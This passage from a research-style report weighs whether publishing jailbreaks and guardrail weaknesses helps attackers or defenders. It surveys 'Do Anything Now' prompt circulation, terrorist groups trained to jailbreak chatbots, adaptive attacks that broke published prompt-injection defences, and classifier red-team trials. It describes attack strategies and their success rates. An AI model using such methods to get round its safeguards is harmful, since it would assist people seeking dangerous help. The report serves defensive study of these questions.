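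Arora and colleagues found some support for Rescorla's point that attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch. On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch, and 16 days after a flaw was announced together with its patch. Publicity can speed up repairs as well as attacks. The paper cites an earlier study by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2005), which found that early disclosure led software companies to release patches sooner.

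Someone who finds a software flaw usually has to decide when and how to publish it. Mitra and Ransbotham compared full disclosure, in which the finder tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, in which the finder first tells the software company or a security firm. Their paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, matched details of each flaw with alerts from a security company's monitoring of its clients' networks in 2006 and 2007. The alerts numbered 2.4 billion and came from 960 firms, according to the researchers' summary for LSE Business Review.

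Attacks after full disclosure spread faster and further but ended sooner, so the total number was about the same. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, which also used data from 960 clients of a security company, found that immediate disclosure slightly reduced the total. Mitra and Ransbotham think attackers gave up earlier because publicity had prompted firms to protect themselves, so they do not conclude that limited disclosure is better. Full disclosure had a larger effect when many other flaws were coming out, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff.

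These results are compatible with the huge increases that Bilge and Dumitras reported. Bilge and Dumitras compared attacks before and after a flaw became public, whereas Mitra and Ransbotham compared two routes to publication, both of which ended with the flaw public. Mitra and Ransbotham's results imply that a period of private notice did not reduce the total number of attacks, but not that publishing a flaw has no effect compared with never publishing it.

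### How far the software results apply to jailbreaks

People who want to misuse a chatbot probably act on publications at least as quickly as software attackers do. Someone who reads about a software flaw usually has to write a program to exploit it, which helps explain why the first attacks on the honeypots took weeks to appear. A working prompt can be used immediately, but if only an explanation is published, the delay may be closer to the one for software.

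Much of the harm from published software flaws fell on people who were slow to install a patch. That danger mostly disappears when a company runs the model itself, since attackers have no patch to study and users have nothing to install. The figures for software therefore don't apply directly to a hosted chatbot.

Mitra and Ransbotham's finding that attacks end sooner after full disclosure is harder to apply to jailbreaks, because it depends on countermeasures that work well enough to make attackers give up. If a retrained classifier blocks the published prompt but misses variants, attackers may adjust the wording and carry on. Publicity would then make attacks start earlier without ending them sooner, so the total number of attacks would rise. Attacks on an open-weight model could continue indefinitely.

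Whether publicity makes AI companies act faster is also uncertain. A software company under pressure usually knows what a finished patch would look like. An AI company can retrain a classifier quickly, but it has to decide how many harmless requests to block and when the result is good enough. Sudden publication may hurt small companies most. Mitra and Ransbotham warn that the burden of disclosure can fall more heavily on poorer or less sophisticated parts of society, and a firm with no security staff that runs an open-weight model is in a similar position.

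### The circulation of "Do Anything Now" prompts

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. The prompts were shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The researchers identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' labels. Three people who independently checked a sample of 400 prompts agreed almost completely on which were jailbreaks.

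Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days. The busiest account shared 36 prompts over 250 days. Its user refined the prompts during that time and quickly moved from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Shen and colleagues then grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts each. A typical small family came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts across seven sources. The researchers suggest that once users found that a prompt worked, they spread it and wrote new versions, while most other prompts soon disappeared.

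The family of jailbreak prompts that includes the original "Do Anything Now" first appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. Variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later, and users were still sharing them in October. Jailbreaks generally appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites 23 days later on average. From September, prompt-collection websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreaks, so people could find one without following a forum.

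One family of jailbreak prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit because Discord users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, in case someone detected them. They evidently thought publicity would make the prompts stop working, which is one of the arguments for publishing a jailbreak. Their caution also limits what researchers can learn from public collections, since people may keep the most valuable prompts to themselves.

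Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 main families. They combined each prompt with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited its models from answering, and tried each combination five times. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a real answer, first without a jailbreak and then with the most effective one.

| Model | Without a jailbreak | With the best jailbreak |
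|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 41% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | over 95% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 53% | 91% |
| ChatGLM | 60% | 97% |
| Vicuna | 48% | 95% |
| Dolly | 86% | 94% |

These success rates are out of date, and even at the time they made jailbreaks look more dangerous than they were. The forbidden questions included requests for legal opinions and political campaign material as well as malware, and the models answered many of them without a jailbreak. The average jailbreak raised ChatGPT's rate from 41 to 69 per cent, well below the rate for the best one. The tests used versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 from March 2023, so they do not show how long each prompt kept working as OpenAI updated its models.

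The other safeguards of the period added little protection. Shen and colleagues tested three filters, and the best reduced the jailbreak success rate by only nine percentage points. Most jailbreak prompts also resembled ordinary role-playing prompts, so a filter that judged prompts by their general meaning would have had trouble telling the two apart.

A version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023 was much more resistant, and 39 of the 55 prompts now worked less than a tenth of the time. OpenAI had not announced a new safeguard, but the researchers could still get past it. When they modestly reworded the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48 to 86 per cent. Users could also learn from their failures without knowing how the safeguards worked. They were probably adapting too, since the average length of their prompts peaked in the three months when OpenAI released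 improved versions.

The earliest of the most effective prompts stayed online for more than 240 days, which casts doubt on the toy calculation's assumption that publicity brings a complete fix within two weeks. If the prompt worked throughout, the 200 attackers in the example would have had about eight months to use it, and the harm would be 1,600 instead of 100. That is far more than the 480 from silence when rediscovery is common. Developers can act faster now, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but the 2023 record shows that a public jailbreak can stay in circulation for months.

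A single block of text is less likely to defeat today's layered guardrails, but older ideas still help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that combinations of simple, public techniques produced universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models in 2026.

### Misuse by armed groups and criminals

Most people who post a jailbreak probably never do anything dangerous with it, but Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, is a much more serious case. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed former members about their use of AI and published the results in summer 2026. The study draws on 57 interviews with 27 people (The Decoder, *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*). The interviews took place in 2025 and 2026 and covered how members got round safeguards (Washington Examiner, *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026).

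The former members said that both of the movement's factions had set up teams to work with chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that each team had five to 20 people. The teams used the chatbots to plan attacks, maintain weapons and design explosive devices. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as writing that users "have successfully circumvented some safeguards". Juelich also told the news agency AFP, in an interview that appears in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that the group had adopted AI faster and more systematically than expected.

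HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that foreign operatives ran repeated in-person training sessions between 2023 and 2025 for the faction aligned with Islamic State. They brought laptops and showed commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak the models. One session drew 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Members of the rival faction said they had received training through other jihadist contacts. Juelich concludes that knowledge of AI is moving along the same routes armed groups have long used to share weapons skills and battlefield tactics.

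Islamic State also supplied encrypted laptops, paid subscriptions and advice on getting round restrictions. According to the study, other branches have probably received similar training. This is plausible because Islamic State routinely passes technical skills between its branches, but the inference is based on interviews with former members of the Nigerian groups.

The interviews are good evidence that jailbreaking had become part of the group's training, but weaker evidence of what it achieved. Former members of an armed group may misremember events, exaggerate them or leave out their own part, and their accounts cannot establish how much the group's weapons improved. A jailbreak was also not always necessary. One former member described asking how to build a bomb and getting a detailed answer, which suggests that the guardrail failed to detect a plain request.

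Even so, the case shows that counting all attackers alike made the toy calculation misleading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some of the former members expressed a clear willingness to use chemical or biological weapons.

There is less detail about ordinary criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks. Shen and colleagues noted that jailbreak prompts were becoming more common in underground services that exploited public models. Neither work traces where those criminals got their methods.

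### Whether attackers learn from research papers

The evidence that dangerous people use jailbreaks is much stronger than the evidence that they learn them from papers. Boko Haram's commanders learned jailbreaks from visiting trainers. The trainers might have read papers, followed forums or experimented, and the commanders may not have known which. A method could also pass from a paper to a forum and then to a trainer, leaving no sign of where it began.

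Users had already invented and shared the jailbreak prompts in "Do Anything Now" before researchers collected them. Shen and colleagues then released their data, arguing that greater awareness would help companies build stronger safeguards. They also reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, but only LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, had acknowledged the report when they submitted the paper.

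Releasing prompts that are already public can still help attackers a little. Forum users often argued about whether a jailbreak worked, so a collection with test results could save a newcomer some effort. It also gives developers examples to train and test against. It is unknown whether anyone used this collection to cause harm, and the fact that the prompts were already public does not rule it out.

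AI companies are in the best position to find out whether attackers use papers. A company could choose a technique with distinctive wording and search its logs for that wording before and after the paper came out, much as Bilge and Dumitras searched for malicious files. A sudden rise in matching prompts would be good evidence that people were copying the paper or something based on it. Many of these prompts would come from curious readers or other researchers, so the company would also have to examine what they were asking for. Attackers who understood the idea and put it in their own words would be harder to identify.

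Even complete logs would not show how much of the misuse publication had caused, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the jailbreak had stayed private. Some attackers might have found the same method a week later, while others might have used a different one or never found it. A count of attacks after publication includes attacks by all of these people.

Software researchers face the same difficulty and deal with it by comparing different flaws. This works only if the flaws are otherwise alike. People who find flaws decide which ones to disclose fully, and they may choose those that a company has ignored or that are especially easy to exploit. Mitra and Ransbotham could adjust for the details of each flaw in a government database, but not for differences that nobody had recorded.

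The comparison is harder still for jailbreaks, because withheld ones are usually invisible. If a researcher keeps a jailbreak secret and no reports of misuse follow, secrecy may have worked, or attackers may have found the same jailbreak and kept quiet about it, as the Discord users tried to do. If misuse follows publication, the publication may have caused it, or the method may already have been spreading.

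Random assignment would give a clearer answer. An organisation that received many jailbreak reports could randomly assign each jailbreak a short or long embargo, then ask developers to count later attempts to use it. The two groups would be alike on average, so any consistent difference in misuse would come from the timing of publication. Such a trial would be acceptable only for jailbreaks that could do little harm, and people who wanted help with serious crimes might respond differently to publication. Because every jailbreak in the trial would eventually be published, it also wouldn't show what happens when one never becomes public.

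## Experiments on published defences and attackers who know them

In an experiment, unlike in the field, researchers can decide what an attacker knows about a guardrail and how many tries the attacker gets. Several teams have run such experiments on defences already published, often with their code.

### Twelve defences and a contest

In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had broken 12 recent defences. Most of these had let through almost no attacks in their designers' own tests. The team tested ten of the defences against prompt injection and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. The paper appeared at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2026.

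The simplest defences in the study add instructions to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Others train the model further on examples of attacks, or use safety classifiers as filters. The remaining two defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know, such as a hidden task that the model will fail if an injection has taken control.

| Kind of defence | Name | Success of adaptive attack |
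|---|---|---:|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Further training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | 100% |
| | MELON | 95% |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters come from tests on agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the figure for MELON comes from tests on Meta's Llama 3.3. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. Attacks on it succeeded 47 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on which of the same seven defences was used, and 75 per cent of the time with no defence.

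Nasr and colleagues defined three levels of access. With full access, an attacker has the model's parameters and can inspect its internal computations. With partial access, the attacker can only send inputs, but sees the scores the model gives to its possible outputs. With the least access, the attacker sees only the final output. Those attacking the filters also received each filter's confidence score, which the owner of a hosted system could easily withhold.

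The researchers gave the attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, not how much computing power it would take to break. For each defence they chose the automated method that seemed most likely to succeed. Each method tries an attack, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next attempt.

They also ran an online contest, in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Contestants and one of the automated methods attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For each combination, at least one contestant succeeded, while the automated method succeeded on 69 per cent of them. That comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people were competing against a single run of a program. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75 per cent, and the other two did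 worse than the program.

### The gap between static and adaptive results

Tests of Spotlighting, which marks off the trusted text in a prompt, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, show how misleading a static test can be. The static test used one standard attack text from AgentDojo, a public collection of tasks for AI agents. In the adaptive test, an automated attacker had up to 800 tries at each task.

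| Model | Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MetaSecAlign | None | 5% | 96% |
| | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 4% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% |
| | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% |
| | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% |

Taken alone, the 1 per cent figure exaggerates how much Spotlighting helped. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama with extra training against injections, and it allowed only 5 per cent without Spotlighting. Most of the low figure is therefore due to that training, which the adaptive attack defeated too. On GPT-5 Mini, the static test gave zero for all three set-ups, even though their adaptive rates differed by as much as 28 percentage points.

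In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on 100 tasks and got past each one more than half the time. One of the defences, further training on failed attacks, had cut the success rate against one agent from 56 to 12 per cent before the attackers adapted. The agents ran on small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and the attackers had full access to the models and the defences, so the exact rates are weak evidence about a large hosted system.

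The gap has not closed since. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested 21 combinations of defences and agents that browse websites by looking at screenshots. Attackers who knew how each defence worked, and had up to ten rounds to revise their attacks, succeeded about 92 per cent of the time on average.

### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

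Part of the gap arises because a static test usually tries each attack once, while an adaptive attacker can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed. Researchers have to hold the number of attempts constant to measure how much learning adds.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had AI models attack other models on 21 tasks, such as keeping a password secret or scoring suppliers fairly, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. The attacker could see the defender's earlier answers, but the defender began each round with no memory of the last. In the first round, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and 1 per cent succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over 15 rounds the success rates rose to 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 per cent respectively, and they were still rising when the test stopped.

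In a separate comparison on three of the tasks, attackers had 15 attempts whether or not they could see their earlier attempts and the answers. Those that could see them won 13 of 36 contests, while those that could not won none. Retrying without this feedback was therefore almost useless on these tasks, although 36 contests is a small sample.

Adaptation matters less when a target is easy to attack. *AgentRedBench* (2026) gave attackers five attempts at agents connected to business software. Of the attacks that succeeded, 65 per cent did so on the first attempt, so a single-round test would have caught most of them. The average number of attempts before success was 1.07 for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.41 for GPT-5.4.

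The attacks in a fixed set are also often out of date or aimed at a different target. When Jain and colleagues replayed input sequences that had already succeeded, they worked again in 67 per cent of trials against the same model but in only 12 per cent against a different one. A designer who tests a new defence with attacks collected from another system may therefore see a low success rate even if the defence does nothing.

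Some designers also train a defence on attacks much like the ones in the test, so it learns to recognise those attacks without learning what makes an instruction harmful. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) attributes failures of agent defences to judging each piece of text separately, without checking whether the agent's action serves the user's task, and to training on examples that cover too few attack strategies.

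Even an adaptive test can make a defence look stronger than it is if it ends too soon. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), most defences looked strong after 25 rounds, but with more rounds, every defence that relied on the model to protect a secret eventually leaked all or nearly all of it.

### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had learned much of this from image classifiers before chatbots became popular. An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier misidentifies it. Researchers proposed many defences against these images, and others broke most of them soon after publication.

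Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Seven shared a weakness: they made it hard for standard attack programs to work out which changes to an image would cause an error, but a better program could still find them. The researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Their attacks did not disprove the claims of one of the other two defences, which trained the classifier on strong attacks, although its accuracy under attack was only 47 per cent.

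Designers responded by testing more of their defences with adaptive attacks. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). The team then attacked 13 recent defences and got past every one, although designers had already tested almost all of them with adaptive attacks. Many designers had reused an attack made for an older defence without changing it to suit their own.

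Tramèr and colleagues suspected that earlier attack papers were partly to blame, because they usually printed the successful attack but not the reasoning and failed attempts behind it. Designers could copy the attack but did not learn how to test a new defence. The team therefore described its whole process for each defence. It contacted the designers before submitting the paper, and all but one acknowledged that the attacks worked.

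This history gives some support to publishing attacks, since designers began testing their defences properly within a few years of seeing earlier ones fail. But the improvement did not carry over to language models. Nasr and colleagues complain that testing of language-model defences in 2025 was worse than testing of image defences a decade earlier, because designers had gone back to fixed lists of attacks.

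### Whether secrecy would have saved the defences

These experiments show that many defences fail against attackers who know about them, but not that secrecy would have prevented these failures. To show that, researchers would have to find that attackers who did not know about a defence did much worse against it, and a few studies have made this comparison.

| Defence | Success of unaware attacker | Success of informed attacker |
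|---|---:|---:|
| Image detector | under 2% | 98–100% |
| Perplexity filter, Vicuna agent | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter, Llama agent | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna agent | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing, Llama agent | 8% | 54% |
| MELON, Llama agent | 76% | 95% |

The image detector is one of ten that Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. It caught 98.5 per cent of attacks by someone who did not know it was there. An attacker who knew its design but did not have the trained detector succeeded 98 per cent of the time, and one with full access always succeeded. Hiding the design would therefore have helped a great deal, but hiding only the weights would have made little difference. Secrecy would have helped the other detectors less, since six of the ten performed much worse than their designers had believed even against unaware attackers.

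The next four rows come from Zhan and colleagues. A perplexity filter rejects text that looks like gibberish, and paraphrasing rewords untrusted text before the agent reads it. Both work mainly against one style of attack, so they are much less useful once an attacker knows to avoid that style.

Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, which gained much less from the attacker's ignorance. MELON detects injections by running the agent a second time with a different task, which the attacker is not supposed to know about. An automated attacker that knew nothing about MELON succeeded on 76 per cent of tasks. Giving it the paper and the code raised its success rate to 95 per cent.

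The difference probably arises because only some of the unaware attackers could test their attacks against the defence. In the first five rows, they prepared their attacks against an undefended system and never found out how the defence responded. MELON's attacker could try an attack on the defended agent, see the result and revise. With that feedback, an attacker can find a gap without knowing why it exists.

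Contestants in the human contest also beat every defence, although they did not know that a defence might be present and the organisers hid the names of the models. They could, however, watch the agent's actions. On Gemini, 90 per cent of attacks got past Google's proprietary Model Armor, the same rate as for Protect AI's published filter. This is only one product, but keeping its design private did not make it noticeably stronger against attackers who could test it.

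Feedback may matter more to attackers than knowledge of the defence's design. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) describes a defence for AI systems that answer medical questions. Attacks written with knowledge of the defence succeeded in 3 to 14 per cent of cases, while attacks revised after each answer, up to five times, succeeded in 27 to 35 per cent. The revised attacks were also stronger against undefended systems, but the defence still prevented a smaller share of their successes, 46 to 60 per cent compared with 71 to 84 per cent for the first group.

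These results fit Swire's argument that hiding a defence helps most when attackers get few tries and learn little from them. They also suggest that some details are more worth hiding than others. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guardrail that restricts an agent to certain kinds of request, and tests it against AI attackers with three levels of knowledge. Telling an attacker which model the guardrail used gave no extra benefit. Giving it the exact list of permitted requests helped most, although the guardrail still blocked over 85 per cent of attacks by the most capable attacker. In the other tests it blocked at least 90 per cent.

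If that result holds elsewhere, a developer could describe a guardrail's general design with little loss of security and keep the detailed rules private. The evidence is weak, however, because the developers were testing their own product and the attacking models, unlike human attackers, often refused to take part. The models' refusal rates on the first turn ranged from 17 to 71 per cent.

There is less experimental evidence on publishing attacks than on publishing defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 versions of real image defences and asked them to write attacks. The best agent succeeded 21 per cent of the time. Adding a published paper that explained how to break the defence did not significantly improve the results, apparently because the models could not make good use of it. AI models have improved so much since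 March 2025 that this finding is now mainly of historical interest, and somebody should repeat the test.

### Limited budgets, bans and layers

A defence that fails against unlimited attempts may still be useful if real attackers have to stop sooner. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated attackers, but their automated attacks did not usually need many queries. On tasks where an attack eventually worked, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Banning accounts after a few suspicious requests could stop many such attacks, but waiting until the hundredth would stop far fewer.

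*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Adaptive injections succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, the rates would be about 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred. The actual rates were lower, presumably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Limiting the attacker to ten attempts instead of a hundred would still have nearly halved the success rate.

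A guardrail can also learn from failed attempts. When Jain and colleagues gave the defending model a memory of earlier rounds, attacks succeeded in 31 per cent of contests instead of 57 per cent. Account monitoring can likewise use failed attempts from separate conversations.

Bans are less useful if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Someone planning an indirect injection can experiment on their own account with the same product, then send the finished attack to a victim. The replay results suggest that such an attack would often still work, but that one developed on a different model usually would not. An exact copy to practise on, such as a classifier's released weights, is therefore especially useful to attackers.

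Another objection is that companies stack defences, whereas Nasr and colleagues tested them one at a time. They say their attacks also beat combinations of guardrails, but give no separate results for stacks of filters. Their tests of MetaSecAlign, a specially trained model, provide some evidence because they combined it with each of seven other defences. Attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time on MetaSecAlign alone and between 64 and 99 per cent of the time with a second defence added. PIGuard, Model Armor and MELON each lowered the rate by at least 12 percentage points, while the other four made little or no difference.

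Two layers may be a weak test of defence in depth, and the layered classifiers that large developers use have withstood expert attack for much longer. Strong filters can also make a system less useful. Gemini completed 74 per cent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without a defence but only 39 per cent with PIGuard or Protect AI. A company would probably have to loosen those filters before using them, which could reduce the protection.

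*AgentShield* (2026) reports better results for a three-layer system that includes fake tools, which expose a hijacked agent when it tries to use them. The researchers wrote 48 attacks to represent attackers with different levels of knowledge, up to complete knowledge of all three layers. The system detected every successful attack on two commercial models but missed seven of 41 on two open-weight models. The attackers ran a fixed set of attacks and did not keep revising them when they failed, so the test was less demanding than the one Nasr and colleagues used.

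Layers are more likely to help if they do not all depend on a model's judgement. In the experiment that ran past 25 rounds, the only defence that never failed was an ordinary program that searched each answer for the secret before sending it. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks an agent's actions against fixed rules. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written to get round it succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. They caution that they tried only one such attack, on a small model, and that a stronger attacker might succeed.

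Nasr and colleagues left out related defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on them would fail in most of the test tasks. They point out that these defences suit only some jobs, since many agents have to read something before they can decide what to do.

Rules of this kind can be public, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, because they restrict what an agent can do even if an attacker has fooled the model. Such rules are much harder to write for jailbreaks. A program can check whether an agent is about to send money to a stranger, or whether an answer contains a particular password, but it has no simple way to recognise every harmful explanation. For a chatbot that only produces text, developers still have to rely mainly on trained models and classifiers, the kinds of defence that did badly in these experiments.

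## Red teaming of real systems and how far it keeps defenders ahead

In most of those experiments the defence stayed the same while the attacker improved. A company that runs a chatbot can change its guardrail after every successful attack, and it uses red teamers to find those attacks early. How far this keeps defenders ahead depends on how much protection they get from each attack they find, and on whether red teamers look for the same weaknesses as real attackers.

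### From a successful attack to a repaired guardrail

The cycle begins when a tester gets an answer that the guardrail should have blocked. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so staff repeat the attack to see how often it works, then test whether it also works with other harmful requests. They must also judge whether the answers would help anyone do harm. Cunningham and colleagues compare each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and count it as harmful if it scores at least half as well on a list of relevant details. A language model does the grading, and it makes mistakes. In a public trial in 2025, Anthropic's grading model refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions overall and 10 per cent of those for one question.

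A developer with several jailbreak reports has to choose which to deal with first. The rating scheme that Ferreira described in November 2026 could help, since it grades a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

Staff then need more examples, because a classifier trained on a single prompt may learn to recognise only that prompt. A language model can write hundreds of variants that apply the same idea to other harmful requests. Staff mix these with harmless messages, retrain the classifier and test it on attacks that were not in the training data. For one such test, Cunningham and colleagues set aside about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work they had not used for training.

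Finally, staff count how many harmless requests the new version blocks, because a classifier could stop every attack by blocking everything. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted their classifiers to flag 0.1 per cent of messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, which let them compare designs that were about equally strict. If the new version blocks too much, staff loosen it and test again.

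### Blocking a class of attacks from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how much protection this cycle can give. They doubted that anyone could build a guardrail that withstands every attack, and proposed that developers focus on spotting new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly.

The researchers used six known kinds of jailbreak, from encoded requests to conversations that escalate gradually, against OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. Each model had a separate classifier that checked incoming messages. The researchers gave the defence at least one successful example of each kind, and a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations. They then attacked again with different harmful requests. To imitate an attacker who adapts, they also tried altered versions of each jailbreak that the defence had not been given.

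All five methods of using the examples helped, and retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each kind of jailbreak, retraining cut the success rate of the same jailbreaks by a factor of more than 240 (99.6 per cent) and that of altered versions by a factor of about 15 (93.6 per cent). Having a language model write text patterns for the system to block also worked well against the original jailbreaks, but lost much more of its effect against the altered versions. Generating more imitations helped far more than using a more capable model to write them.

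Retraining hardly increased the number of harmless messages that the system refused. This may be partly because Peng and colleagues used harmless messages from WildChat both to train the classifier and to test it. The original classifier was probably not trained on messages from that collection, so some of the improvement may have come from training on messages similar to those in the test.

The 15-fold figure is more useful for judging how the defence would fare against attackers who adapt, but it is probably optimistic. The researchers chose the altered jailbreaks in advance, so nobody studied the retrained classifier to find a way round it. They also assumed that the developer can identify a successful jailbreak soon after it happens. An attacker has no reason to report one, so in practice the developer relies on account monitoring, red teamers and outsiders who volunteer what they find.

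Three of the five researchers later worked on Anthropic's classifiers, and the company's repair of Fable 5 after Amazon's report resembled their method. The repair stopped the reported technique about as thoroughly as retraining had stopped familiar jailbreaks in 2024, but it also blocked more harmless requests, a side effect that had barely appeared in the experiments.

### Anthropic's trials of its classifiers

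Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype before it published its first classifier design. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic could not easily have offered it to customers.

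Anthropic then built a more practical version. In an automated test with 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts, 86 per cent got past Claude alone and 4.4 per cent got past Claude with the classifiers. In February 2025 the company opened a demonstration of this kind of system to the public for a week. The demonstration set eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts over a combined total of about 3,700 hours.

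Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two, although Anthropic judged that only one had found a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to feed the model parts of the final answer. (Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary from January 2026, attributes the universal jailbreak to the earlier bounty programme, but it came from the demonstration.)

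The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them. But the demonstration lasted only a week and the successes came at the end, so a longer one might well have produced more.

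Anthropic's next tests compared four designs. Red teamers again tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack is a serious weakness if it got harmful answers to more than five of the questions, and universal if it got them to all eight.

| Design | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost relative to first design |
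|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% |

The final design saves compute by using a probe to check every exchange and sending only about 5.5 per cent of them to a classifier that takes more compute to run. Combining the two also works better than using either alone, because they tend to make different mistakes.

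The improvement in security is less certain. At the first design's rate of serious weaknesses, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four on average, but if such finds occur at random, there was still about a 12 per cent chance of seeing no more than one. Testers also spent fewer hours on the final design (1,736) than on the public demonstration. If one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours was typical, a trial that short would find none about 63 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging, but a system no stronger than the one in the demonstration could easily have produced it.

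The questions, the payments and the models behind the classifiers also varied between trials. The zero for the third design covers only people in the bounty programme. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. AISI's automated attack of February 2026 also produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard multiple-choice science questions, which it answered correctly 74 per cent of the time. Under one of the attacks that had defeated the first design, this fell to 49 per cent, and under another to 32 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They warned that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that weakened the model less. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek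 and colleagues, 2026) cites newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so developers cannot rely on it as a safeguard.

### How long experts need

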